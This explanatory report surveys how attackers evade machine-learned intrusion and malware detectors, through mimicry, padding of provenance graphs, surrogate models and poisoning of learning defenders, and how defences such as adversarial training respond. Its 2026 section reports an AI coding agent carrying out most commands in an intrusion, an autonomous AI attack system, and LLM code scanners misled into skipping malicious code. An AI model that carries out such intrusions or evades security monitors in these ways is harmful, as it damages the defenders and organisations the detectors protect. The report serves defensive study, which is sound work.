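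To describe G, Wagner and Soto listed the calls that do the harm, in order, and allowed any number of filler calls between them. A filler call is one whose effect does not matter to the attacker, such as a request that fails. The detector ignored whether calls succeeded, so it could not distinguish a failed request from a successful one. They found that nearly every Linux system call could serve as filler. Since P and G both have this simple form, a program can check whether they overlap and, if they do, produce a trace that belongs to both. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the check took less than a second.

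Suppose a program normally repeats the calls a, b, c, and the detector accepts only the consecutive pairs it has seen, which are "a, b", "b, c" and "c, a". An attacker can use any of the three calls as filler.

| Calls the attacker needs, in order | Shortest trace the detector accepts |
|---|---|
| a, c | a, b, c |
| c, b | c, a, b |
| a, d | None, because d never occurs in normal use |

The detector would flag "a, c", but adding one filler call makes the sequence acceptable. An attacker who needs d can't avoid detection by adding filler calls.

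The same definition covers a recurrent network that flags traces scoring above a threshold θ, with P as the set of traces scoring θ or less. The network's hidden state can take far too many values for an exact search like Wagner and Soto's, so an attacker would have to search approximately, but the condition for success is the same. Raising θ to reduce false alarms adds traces to P and removes none, so a defender who raises it to stay within a limit on alarms also gives mimicry attacks more traces to choose from.

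The condition concerns only whether an undetected version of an attack exists, not how often attackers find it. The total variation bound, by contrast, limits the detection rate for attacks as they occur in practice.

An attacker can do some kinds of harm without changing the trace of system calls. Wagner and Soto imagined an attacker who controls a mail program and makes it change "is" to "isn't" in every third message from a company's chief executive. The program would make the same system calls as before, so no detector that reads only those calls could detect the change. They thought an attacker could do only limited damage to the rest of the machine this way. But on a military system, altering a few words or coordinates could be the whole purpose of the attack.

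### Can every attack be rewritten?

Many attacks cannot be disguised by adding filler, including the first one Wagner and Soto tried. They trained pH on two days of activity by a file-transfer server, and it detected a published attack on that server. Their search found no overlap between P and G, because three of the calls the attack needed, like the call d in the example, never occurred in the server's normal use.

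They then changed what the attack did. The original opened a command shell, which let an intruder type any command. The new version only added a hidden administrator account, which did not require the three missing calls. The search now found a trace of about 135 calls, only eight of which did the harm. The trace contained no sequence the detector would have counted as abnormal, so a lower threshold would not have caught it either.

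The objection therefore applies more strongly to a particular attack than to an attacker's goal. Most goals can be reached in several ways, and a detector that rules out one method protects the machine only if all the others are ruled out too. Ruling out one method still has some value, because it forced the attacker in this example to give up the command shell and decide every action in advance, without seeing how the machine responded. A state that has studied a target for months can probably manage this. It is harder for a criminal who runs one script against thousands of different machines, although Wagner and Soto expected script writers to build in evasion once a detector became common.

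Some goals also require conspicuous behaviour, such as ransomware's need to overwrite many files. An attacker could hide this by encrypting one file every ten minutes, but 900 files would take more than six days, and somebody would probably try to open an encrypted one before the attack finished. An intruder who wants a single document doesn't need to do anything so conspicuous.

The experiment showed that mimicry was a real risk, but it is weak evidence of how practical such attacks are, as Wagner and Soto acknowledged. They did not turn the trace into a working attack or run it on a protected machine. Instead, they fed the list of calls to a related detector, which was stricter than pH. The study covered one attack, one server program, one version of Linux and one detector. It also assumed that the attacker could take control of the server without leaving any sign in the trace. If the break-in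 produces unusual calls, the detector may raise an alarm before the disguised part begins.

### Mimicry against provenance graphs

Detectors that learn from provenance graphs can still be evaded, although the context these graphs record makes them seem well suited to stopping such attacks. Filler calls that touch no file, process or connection, for example, leave little in a graph. In *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) attacked five of these detectors: StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, Pagoda and a neural network modelled on a closed commercial system. They evaded every detector every time, in more than 100 recorded attacks. They had built the neural network themselves, and had rebuilt Pagoda because the original depended on obsolete software.

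The attacks worked because each detector reduces a graph to a short summary and compares it with summaries of normal graphs, since whole graphs with millions of edges are too large to compare. Goyal and colleagues left the harmful part of each attack unchanged. They made the process under the attacker's control start new processes that did ordinary things, such as visiting websites, until the summary looked normal. Harmless events dilute the average score of a long trace in a similar way.

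ProvDetector summarizes a graph by its 20 rarest paths and raises an alarm if at least three of them look abnormal. If 18 of the 20 are familiar from training, only two are left for the attack, which is too few to trigger the alarm. The detector does not examine the rest of the attack, even though it is in the graph.

The table compares the approximate number of edges the researchers had to add with the size of an average normal graph. One dataset consists of web browsing sessions and the other comes from a DARPA exercise.

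| Detector | Browsing sessions | DARPA exercise |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 250,000 to 300,000 (85% or more) | 80,000 (under 2%) |
| Unicorn | 40,000 (14%) | 80,000 (under 2%) |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 (3%) | 10,000 (0.2%) |

These are large numbers of events, but the attack graphs in the browsing data were small, averaging about 28,000 edges against 295,000 for normal graphs. Even the heaviest padding brought them only to about normal size, so a detector that counted events would not have flagged them. The researchers later found that choosing the added activity better reduced the number of added edges needed to evade StreamSpot on this data to 40,000.

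An attacker may not need to know a detector's exact settings to evade it. Goyal and colleagues changed one important setting in each of three detectors and reused the graphs they had made for the original settings. The graphs still evaded detection every time, except that ProvDetector caught 14% of them at one setting. Running StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector together did not prevent evasion, because one combination of added activity evaded all three.

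The team also staged a small live attack on a virtual machine. With access to the victim's logs, they evaded all three detectors. Without the logs, they guessed what normal browsing looked like by visiting popular websites on their own machine. This evaded StreamSpot and Unicorn, and partly succeeded against ProvDetector. The victim machine normally visited only two websites, so its behaviour was far easier to guess than that of a busy server or a military control system.

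A general-purpose method did much worse than these tailored attacks. The researchers ran a reinforcement-learning program that alters graphs to mislead classifiers, and it did not evade StreamSpot once in seven days. The 100% success rate therefore applies to attackers who understand how a detector summarises its data. It was also measured on detectors that judge a whole graph or a small selection of its paths, and newer detectors often work differently.

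### Detectors that judge single nodes and edges

Many recent detectors score each node (a process, file or connection) or each edge between two nodes, so ordinary activity added elsewhere in the graph should matter less. If an attacker adds 250,000 harmless edges to a graph of 28,000, the original edges fall to about 10% of the total, which can hide them in a summary of the whole graph. But a detector that scores each edge still scores the one that connects a malicious program to the attacker's server.

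The evidence so far supports this reasoning, at least for the attack that Goyal and colleagues published. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented eight graph-based detectors in a common framework to compare them fairly. According to *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), this benchmark found that mimicry had little effect on detectors that judge single nodes or edges. The 2026 paper presents ProvFusion, a detector that scores each node by its attributes, such as a file's path, by its position in the graph, and by how plausible its interactions are. It then combines these scores in seven ways and flags the node if at least four of the seven vote for it. When the team ran Goyal and colleagues' attack against ProvFusion, the detector's accuracy fell only modestly.

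Detectors that are "largely unaffected" by mimicry can still miss most of an attack. On one recording from DARPA's 2018 exercise, ProvFusion flagged 24 of 68 malicious nodes, and Velox, the detector that Bilot and colleagues proposed, flagged nine, each with one false alarm. An analyst may need only one good alert to start an investigation, and by that measure ProvFusion did much better, with alerts in 13 of 14 attacks across six recordings. A mimicry test shows less about a detector that misses many nodes, because an attacker has less reason to disguise those nodes and a detection rate near zero cannot fall much further. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* concludes that the existing detectors it tested were not viable for practical use, despite reports of nearly perfect accuracy.

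Yang, Xu and colleagues found that detectors that score single edges gave some malicious interactions low scores because the same kind of event was common in normal use. Detectors that score nodes could flag some of these interactions, but they also flagged harmless novelties, such as a file with an unfamiliar path. On another recording from 2018, two of the node-scoring detectors each flagged more than 90,000 harmless nodes.

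### Binding identity to behaviour

ProvAgent, which combines a graph network with investigating agents, tries to detect mimicry by checking whether a node behaves like its name. Its graph network first learns how each named program, file or network port normally behaves. A process called nginx, for example, should behave like the web server of that name. If it searches through files as the utility "find" does, that is suspicious, even though searching through files is normal for other programs.

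The network turns each node's behaviour into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. For each identity c, it calculates the centre μ_c of the points seen in normal use and the smallest radius R_c that takes in nearly all of them (98% in the preferred setting). It flags a node with behaviour z and claimed identity c if

distance(z, μ_c) > R_c

or if z is closer to the centre of some other identity. Adding random harmless activity can therefore backfire, because a web server that suddenly behaves partly like a browser has moved away from its own centre.

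Yan and colleagues applied Goyal and colleagues' published attack code to a DARPA recording from 2018 and found that ProvAgent's detection stayed stable. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested only one recording. Even without mimicry, the graph network flagged 19 malicious nodes in that recording, missed 53 and raised 1,941 false alarms. Many of the false alarms across the tests came from programs that make similar system calls. The network could confuse "mv", which moves files, with "sleep", which only waits. If it can confuse harmless programs with such different purposes, it can probably also mistake some malicious behaviour for that of the expected program.

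Binding identity to behaviour is also least useful against the misuse of administration tools. An intruder who manages a remote machine with a genuine remote-management tool produces a process with the right name and the right behaviour. Tools that can do almost anything, such as a command shell, vary greatly in normal use, so their radius must be large to avoid constant false alarms.

Yan and colleagues argue that an attacker who imitates normal behaviour must still use the system's resources, and that this leaves a lasting record of cause and effect. This is true as long as the sensors work and nobody alters the logs, and the record is valuable to an investigator who already knows where to look. But a detector can use the record only if it differs from the one legitimate work leaves.

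### An attacker who adapts

Yan and colleagues and the ProvFusion team both tested their own detectors with an attack that other researchers had designed against older ones. In Wagner and Soto's terms, each test took particular traces from G, the traces that achieve the attacker's goal, and showed that many of them were not in P, the traces the detector lets through. To show that no undetected attack exists, they would have to show that G and P have no traces in common. The attack was also designed to fool a summary of a whole graph, so it is a poor sample of what someone would try against a detector that scores each node.

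In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban adapted an attack to each of four detectors that score single nodes, and average recall fell from about 80% to about 20%. The detectors' false positive rates mostly stayed the same, so defenders would have had little warning that anything was wrong. But on recordings from OpTC, the later DARPA dataset, three of the four detectors lost only 6 to 14 percentage points of recall on average, though one of those three had caught fewer than a third of the malicious nodes before the attack.

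The result shows that judging single nodes does not by itself protect a detector. Neither ProvAgent nor ProvFusion was among the four, so we can't conclude that either would fail. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) gives similar evidence for the related task of finding the part of a graph that contains the attack. Ordinary-looking additions to the graph made its system worse at this, although retraining on the altered graphs made the detector more robust to the same kind of addition.

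A more convincing test would give a capable team the new detector's design and enough time to develop an attack against it through repeated attempts. If the team failed, that would still not prove that P and G have no trace in common, but it would be much better evidence about the detector than the failure of an attack built for something else. Such tests are expensive, and their results can become outdated whenever the defender retrains the detector or the attacker finds a new method. They are still the relevant tests for a military buyer, because a hostile state can practise against the same products.

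## How adversaries probe and mislead a learned detector

A mimicry attack hides among normal activity. An attacker can also study the detector to find inputs it misclassifies, which need not resemble normal activity. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it, without changing its real effect. How easily an attacker can find one depends largely on their access to the detector.

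### What an attacker can know

*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two extremes of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its learned weights, and can calculate how any change would affect the score. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the design. Grey-box attackers fall between the two. They might know what the sensor records but not what kind of model processes the records.

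The table rates the ways an attacker might get access to a detector on a military network. No public data shows how often each case occurs, so the entries are judgments.

| Access | Commercial product | In-house military model |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | Possible, by taking apart a purchased copy or breaking into the vendor | Possible, by theft or from captured equipment |
| A copy to test offline | Likely for a state, which can buy one | Unlikely without theft |
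| Repeated queries to the live detector | Possible but risky | Possible but risky |
| None | A fallback | The usual case |

A purchased copy is especially useful because an attacker can test hundreds of versions of an attack on it without the defender seeing the failures. On an ordinary office network, the deployed product may use its vendor's cloud service, which an offline copy can't reproduce. On a classified network, the product can't reach that service, so the attacker's copy may match it more closely. Thresholds and exclusions will still differ from site to site, though Goyal and colleagues' attacks on graph-based detectors mostly worked even when settings changed.

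Nobody can buy an in-house model, but that protects it only until an adversary gets a copy. If the model runs on every endpoint, an intruder who takes over one laptop might be able to steal it, and so might an enemy who captures a vehicle or drone.

Querying a live detector is risky for an attacker because each failed attempt at evasion may raise an alarm. The attacker also may not learn the verdict, since the alert goes to an analyst. But if the detector automatically kills the processes it flags, it reveals the verdict to the attacker.

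### From queries to a surrogate

A detector's decision boundary separates the traces it flags from those it does not. If the detector returns a score, an attacker can make a small change and see whether the score rises or falls. A verdict alone reveals less, but an attacker can combine several verdicts to locate the boundary. Suppose the attacker has one trace that the detector flags, one that it does not, and a way to produce traces anywhere in between. Testing the midpoint shows which half of the gap contains the boundary, and halving the gap ten times in this way narrows the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the original gap. But with programs, many of the traces in between may be impossible to produce.

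An attacker can also use the detector's verdicts to train a surrogate, a model of their own meant to give the same answers. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate and can practise on it unseen. Attempts to copy models through queries are common outside laboratories. Google (2026) reported in February that it had seen and stopped frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy AI models. Their purpose was corporate espionage rather than evading a detector.

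An input that misleads the surrogate often misleads the detector too, which researchers call transfer. A simple model shows why. Suppose the detector's score is w · x + b, where x is the list of numbers that describes a trace and w is a list of learned weights. A change δ in x changes the score by w · δ, and the most effective change of a given size points directly against w. An attacker who does not know w can move against the surrogate's weights instead. The detector's score then falls by

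cos θ × the largest possible fall

where θ is the angle between the two lists of weights. At 60 degrees the attacker gets half the best possible effect, and at 90 degrees none. Two models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar clues, which keeps the angle small. Neural networks are not linear, but the same reasoning holds approximately for small changes.

### Why programs are harder to alter than pictures

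Much of the early research on adversarial inputs used images. An attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice, and the result is still a picture. System calls can't be changed by such small amounts, since a program either opens a file or does not. The altered program also has to run and still do the harm the attacker intended.

Digregorio and colleagues write g(e) for the list of features that a program e produces when it runs, and M for the model that classifies those features. The attacker needs a program e′ that still does what e did but for which M(g(e′)) is "harmless". Finding features that M misclassifies is not enough, because there may be no working program that produces them. Attackers usually add calls and keep the original ones, because removing a call could break the program.

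Programs make different calls from run to run, so an alteration calculated for one recorded trace may fail on the next run. Digregorio and colleagues found in early experiments that misleading the classifier on a recorded trace was not enough to evade the whole detection system.

Programs are easier to alter than pictures in one respect. A person would notice a picture covered in random dots, but nobody reads most traces, so an attacker can add a lot of activity before anyone notices. The main drawbacks are that the attack takes longer and the detector may flag the extra activity as unusual.

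### Attacks on recurrent detectors

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, carried out one of the first attacks on recurrent malware detectors. The detectors read sequences of API calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system's standard libraries. Hu and Tan trained a surrogate network to imitate the detector's verdicts and a second network to insert irrelevant calls into malicious sequences. They tested the attack on six LSTM designs, which had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.94 on the test data before the attack. The detectors missed most of the altered sequences.

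Hu and Tan gave the attacker and the defender separate training data, as they would have in practice. But the study used only 180 programs, 36 of them for testing, and the attacker could query the detector freely throughout training. Hu and Tan also altered only the recorded sequences and never ran a modified program. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes the attack as infeasible in practice because an inserted call could stop the program before it did any harm.

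Rosenberg and colleagues addressed this problem in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) by adding calls in a way that kept the malware working. Their attack succeeded against several recurrent designs, including GRUs, and against non-recurrent models. This is good evidence that the attack transfers between types of model, which matters because an attacker who does not need to know the type needs much less information. However, according to Digregorio and colleagues, the team counted an attack as successful if the detector misjudged the altered sequence, without rerunning the altered program to check.

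Digregorio and colleagues recorded each malicious program several times in a sandbox, calculated which calls to add, modified the program and ran it again. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector misclassified the new trace. They tested two published detectors that combine a bidirectional LSTM with other layers. Before the attack, one had a recall of 98% and the other 71%.

The attack misled the detectors on 99% of recorded sequences by adding an average of 27 calls. When the programs were modified and run again, up to 99% evaded detection and 89% kept their original behaviour. If both figures held for the same set of programs, at least 88% would have evaded detection and still worked.

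These results largely answer the objection that adversarial inputs exist only in theory, but they do not show that the same programs would get past a commercial product. The team described its analysis as preliminary, ran everything in a sandbox and attacked one model at a time. Modifying a program also changes its file, and a product's other checks might detect that change.

### The ransomware case study

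Yang and Sahita (2020) built a ransomware detector at Intel Labs and then attacked it (*Towards a Resilient Machine Learning Classifier*). They ran about 22,000 ransomware programs for five minutes each on real PCs, because some malware does nothing in a virtual machine. A script imitated a user's keystrokes and mouse movements, and decoy files gave the ransomware something to encrypt. About 4,400 of the programs attacked the decoys. They also recorded harmless activity from about 100 ordinary programs and from office computers.

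The sensor recorded when a program created, renamed, deleted or changed a file. For each change, it also measured entropy, or how random the file's contents looked, on a scale from 0 to 1. Encrypted files score close to 1 and ordinary files around 0.5. Yang and Sahita sorted entropy into six bands, which gave nine kinds of event, and trained a small LSTM on sequences of these events. It was 98.7% accurate, with a false positive rate of 1.4%.

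In live use this detector performed poorly even though nobody was trying to mislead it. It recognised ransomware late, missed some of it when the window was short, and raised false alarms about ordinary programs. Part of the problem was that the detector had learned from full five-minute recordings, while about 20% of the ransomware attacked the decoys within a second of starting and another 20% waited more than 160 seconds. Yang and Sahita added thousands of shorter extracts to the training data, which fixed or reduced the late and missed detections. To reduce false alarms, they also recorded whether each file was in a system folder, where ordinary programs do much of their work. The LSTM's false positive rate on about 22,000 clean recordings then fell from 0.09% to 0.04%.

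They then wrote a program to act as the attacker. It encrypted, renamed and deleted files as ransomware does, but it could also vary the pattern of its file activity and how random the encrypted files looked. In this grey-box attack, they assumed that the attacker knew the detector used file events and entropy, but not what kind of model it was or what weights it had learned. The program soon found ways to evade detection.

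To find out why, Yang and Sahita edited a recording of ransomware and gave each version to the LSTM. The table shows the scores, where 1 means certainly ransomware.

| Change to the recording | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Events shuffled | 0.88 |
| Second half moved before the first | 0.83 |
| Order of events reversed | 0.81 |
| Five harmless events inserted between malicious ones | 0.84 |
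| Six harmless events inserted between malicious ones | 0.01 |

Reordering the events made surprisingly little difference for a network designed to read sequences. Inserting up to five events also had little effect, but a sixth reversed the verdict, so a tester who stopped at five would have concluded that the detector was robust. The sudden drop remains when the output p is converted to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which removes the effect of squeezing the output into the range from 0 to 1. The log-odds fell from 3.2 to 1.7 with five inserted events and to −4.6 with six, so the sixth event had about four times the effect of the first five together.

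Yang and Sahita also estimated how much each event contributed to the score. In the version with six insertions, events involving the decoy files still counted as evidence of ransomware, but each contributed less than a tenth as much as in the original. The harmless events had diluted their effect, as ordinary activity dilutes the average score of a long trace.

The remedy was to collect every version of the attack that the detector had missed, label it malicious, add it to the training data and retrain the detector. The attacking program then tried again, and after several rounds it could no longer easily evade the detector.

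Yang and Sahita give no miss rates from before or after the retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Every round also used the same attacking program with the same kinds of disguise. A detector trained on those disguises may still fail against a different one, and the jump between five and six events shows how suddenly it can fail. Yang and Sahita concluded that a model based on a few simple features would not be robust, and they recommended combining several kinds of evidence.

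### Attackers that learn by trial and error

Attackers can also use reinforcement learning. An agent alters a piece of malware, tests whether the detector still flags it, and receives a reward if the detector misses it. The agent can change the program itself, so it doesn't have to find a program that matches a list of features. Of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 15 used reinforcement learning to create adversarial inputs.

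In the review's own experiment, agents edited reports of what malware had done in a sandbox until a research detector misclassified them. Agents that chose their edits at random did well. Trained agents could do better, but not reliably, even with access to the detector's internal state. Most of the success therefore came from the list of permitted edits, which people had designed, so the agents' learning may matter less than it seems. The agents altered reports rather than working programs, so the experiment does not show whether the edited malware would have run.

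An attacker may therefore need only a list of harmless changes and the patience to try them. Defenders can also run a useful first test with little effort by making random changes to known attacks. Trained agents sometimes fail too, as Goyal and colleagues' agent did against StreamSpot. Few public results exist for commercial endpoint products, and a state with a successful agent would have good reason to keep it secret.

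### Misleading a defender that learns

Attackers can interfere with a reinforcement-learning defender in more ways than with a fixed classifier. Its behaviour depends on its observations and rewards, and an attacker may be able to falsify either. If this happens while the defender is still learning, it can keep acting on what it wrongly learned after the interference stops.

Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, from the University of Melbourne and Australia's defence department, tested such an attack in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019). On an emulated network of 100 machines with 172 links, an intruder spread from a few compromised machines towards a critical server. The defending agent could isolate a machine, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing. Without tampering during training, the best agents saved 92 machines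 in one scenario and 82 in another.

The attacker then falsified part of what the defender observed during training. At each step it could make up to two safe machines look compromised and up to two compromised machines look safe. It could not see the defender's model and saw only about a third or half of the network, so it trained a surrogate model on that part. It used the surrogate to choose the false reports that would make the defender's best action look worst.

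In the strongest version of the attack, the intruder reached the critical server in almost every experiment. A surrogate trained with one learning algorithm also worked against a defender that used a different one, so Han and colleagues concluded that keeping the model secret was not an effective defence. The attack generally worked better when the attacker could see half of the network rather than a third, because the surrogate then resembled the real defender more closely. Under one restriction on which machines the attacker could falsify, one false report of each kind per step did more damage than two, because the attacker could spread the false reports over more training steps.

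The team also tested a countermeasure that searches for reports that are likely false and reverses them. It reduced the share of experiments in which the intruder reached the server to below 30% on average, but it slowed training considerably.

The experiment tested decisions about isolating machines, not the detection of malicious processes. It also let the attacker alter the defender's observations throughout training. That would be hard to do to a military agent trained in a closed laboratory, but much easier if the agent kept learning during a mission, which is the most ambitious option in Kott and colleagues' design.

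Han and colleagues also tried falsifying about 5% of the rewards, which worked less well than falsifying observations in their early trials. But an attacker may be able to influence rewards without breaking into anything. If an administrator rewards the agent for correct alarms and penalises false ones, as Draelos and colleagues proposed, the attacker could repeatedly cause harmless events that look like the start of an attack.

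In an invented example, the agent values an alarm in that situation at 3 points, each false alarm costs it 1 point, and its learning rate is 0.1. If nothing follows an alarm, the estimate after n false alarms is

−1 + 4 × 0.9ⁿ

The value the agent assigns to raising an alarm falls below zero at the fourteenth false alarm. If staying silent has a value of zero, the agent then stops raising alarms in that situation, just when the attacker is ready to begin. This would happen even though the administrator had judged every alarm honestly.

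### Poisoning through retraining

Poisoning, or corrupting what a model learns from, can affect ordinary detectors as well as reinforcement-learning agents. For example, developers often collect malware from public sites and label it by the votes of antivirus engines, so an attacker could corrupt a detector's labels by submitting misleading files, without access to the network it protects. Kaya and colleagues' models learned to flag harmless Roblox software because of accidental labeling errors.

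An intruder can also evade a detector that is regularly retrained by changing a process's behavior gradually. Suppose a detector flags any process that sends over 20% more data than normal, and each week it resets the normal level to the latest amount it observed and did not flag. An intruder who increases the traffic by 15% a week never triggers an alarm, and after 20 weeks the process is sending about 16 times as much data as at the start. A detector that never retrained would have flagged it in the second week.

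Defenders have to weigh the need to retrain as normal activity drifts against the risk of training the detector on an intruder's activity. Military accreditation slows retraining, but the delay also gives reviewers time to notice that the detector's definition of normal has shifted. They may miss a gradual shift, or be unable to tell it from a real change in workload. An intruder can cause this shift without planning to, since a detector retrained during an intrusion as long as Volt Typhoon's would learn from the intruder's activity.

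### What attackers did in 2026

Attackers have misled AI-based security tools outside the laboratory. In September 2026 the Israeli news site ynet, citing research by Google, reported that a criminal group had made automated code scanners based on language models skip its malicious code, which kept running. Those scanners read source code and do not monitor running processes. According to the same report, an Iranian state group had tried to reverse-engineer software licensing to get around advanced corporate defences. Such reverse-engineering is closer to studying a purchased product, but it is still not an adversarial input to a learned detector.

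Documented cases of attackers misleading a learned detector are rare compared with intrusions that exploit stolen passwords or unpatched software. This may be partly because a successful attempt raises no alarm. Even if investigators later find the intrusion, they may not be able to tell whether the attacker misled the detector or the detector would have missed the attack anyway.

Attackers can also simply write new programs and test them. In the Navy prize challenge, the best learned endpoint product caught only 45.5% of previously unseen malicious programs. If an attacker wrote three unrelated programs and tried them on a purchased copy of that product, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.455³, or about 91%. Surrogates and calculated changes are worth the effort mainly against a detector that catches nearly all malicious programs made without them.

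Some attackers have used AI to disguise their code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes malware used against Ukrainian organisations that contains large amounts of harmless filler written by a language model. One program had 32 queries about whether the computer was on daylight saving time. Other malware uses a language model to rewrite its code so that it no longer matches a signature. Google called many of these efforts experimental. Filler that never runs may confuse a scanner that reads code, but it adds nothing to the trace of a running process.

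AI has changed the speed and scale of attacks. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026) reports that a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and reached 400 million records. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, generated and executed about three-quarters of the commands used to control the compromised machines. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who, in the second quarter of 2026, planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The traffic came from the cloud systems of an organisation the attacker had already compromised, so it appeared to come from legitimate addresses.

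Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets in September, but by November it had. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes a system that compared software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked machines that had not installed it, without human intervention. Its operator seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

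Most of these attacks used familiar methods. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed weaknesses, but much faster and on a much larger scale. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported similar findings from research released around the Black Hat security conference in August.

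The speed of attackers' AI tools may help learned detectors for now. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that Google found these tools act quickly at the expense of stealth and leave recognisable traces. Attackers had used one of them in intrusions against the US aerospace sector. An agent that scans hundreds of machines in a few minutes behaves very differently from most employees, although it also leaves defenders less time to respond.

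Google expects the tools to become stealthier as models improve. The tools already use the results of earlier attempts to choose their next steps, as an attacker must when probing a detector. Google describes attackers using this process to find and exploit software weaknesses. To use it against a purchased copy of a detector, an attacker would mainly need to change the goal, and would save much of the expert labour that has made such attacks expensive.

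## Defences against evasion and what they cost

Yang and Sahita's ransomware detector became harder to evade after they retrained it on attacks it had missed. This was a form of adversarial training, in which the defender attacks a model during training and teaches it to classify those attacks correctly. Defenders can also combine detectors, randomise them, limit the features they rely on, or add protections that don't use a model. Each option lowers accuracy, slows detection or takes staff time.

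### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as a search for the model settings θ that minimise

average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

x is an input, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The maximum represents the attacker, who picks the most damaging change in S. The defender then picks the model settings that make this worst loss as small as possible.

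In the invented example below, a defender chooses between two settings.

| Version of the attack | Loss with setting A | Loss with setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Five harmless events added | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| One call replaced by an equivalent | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Ordinary training covers only the unchanged attack, so the defender picks A. If S also includes added events, A's worst loss is 2.0 and B's is 0.5, so the defender picks B. But B does much worse than A when the attacker replaces a call, a change the defender left out of S.

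If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack in S can mislead the model. In practice, training has to search for the worst change and may not find it. The protection also covers only changes in S. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) shows this with a detector that converts program files into images. One attack had full access to the model and altered the image's pixels directly. The other, MalGuise, used only the detector's score and rewrote the program in ways that kept it working. Without a defence, the pixel attack always succeeded and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time. The best defences reduced each attack's success to about 3%, but training against one attack did not reliably protect against the other. The pixel attack still succeeded every time against detectors trained on MalGuise.

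The most thorough MalGuise training lowered the detection rate for unaltered malware by 32 to 44 percentage points and took 77 times as long as ordinary training. A less thorough version let 5% of attacks through, but it lowered detection by at most four points and took about three times as long as ordinary training. If the original detector caught 80% of malware, the less thorough version would catch at least 76% before the attack and about 72% after it. The most thorough version let fewer attacks through, but it would catch at most 48% before the attack and about 47% after it.

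Training on more varied attacks seems to make detectors harder to evade. In *REPLICANT* (2026), a detector trained against an attacker that tried many different sequences of changes also resisted one it had not been trained against. Adversarial training initially lowered the average F-score by about 3 to 6 points, depending on the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that training helped when an attacker could alter only a few bytes of a file, but not when the attacker could alter many. The paper also notes that attackers can train their surrogates in the same way.

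Repeated retraining may eventually fail. In *RHMD* (2017), Khasawneh and colleagues repeatedly evaded and retrained a neural network that classified running programs by the processor instructions they executed. Each new version caught the previous round's evasive malware but missed the next round's. After seven rounds, the network could no longer separate malware from normal programs. The malware also became slower with each round, so a real attacker might have given up earlier.

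### MirGuard

Adversarial training usually needs malicious examples to alter, and recorded intrusions are scarce. *MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) alters normal activity instead. It trains its detector on provenance graphs and makes two altered copies of each by adding or removing nodes and edges, or by giving a node the attributes of another node of the same type. Rules exclude impossible changes, such as a file connecting to the network without a process.

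A graph neural network converts each copy into a list of numbers. Training lowers

−ln [ e^(sim(a, b)/τ) / Σ e^(sim(a, k)/τ) ]

where a and b are the lists for two copies of the same graph, "sim" measures their similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum also covers unrelated graphs k. The loss is small when the two copies are much more similar to each other than to anything else. This method, called contrastive learning, teaches the network to ignore the kinds of alteration that separate the copies. The detector then groups normal activity into clusters. It flags anything whose distance from the nearest cluster centre is too large compared with the average distance in training.

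Adding harmless edges to a malicious process should therefore move it only slightly towards a normal cluster. The table gives F-scores on DARPA's 2018 CADETS recording for simulated attacks that altered 50% of their targets.

| Attack | ThreaTrace | MAGIC | FLASH | MirGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Edges added to malicious nodes | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.657 | 0.887 |
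| Attributes of malicious nodes changed | 0.797 | 0.920 | 0.871 | 0.963 |
| Both | 0.489 | 0.655 | 0.777 | 0.872 |
| Structure of the training data altered | 0.589 | 0.631 | 0.522 | 0.899 |

MirGuard's worst result corresponds to precision and recall of about 87%. Contrastive learning seems to account for much of this robustness. When the team replaced it with other methods, the F-score under a milder combined attack fell to between 0.64 and 0.84. The extra protection required little computing time. Training took 214 seconds, compared with 151 for MAGIC, and analysis was faster than with any of the other three detectors.

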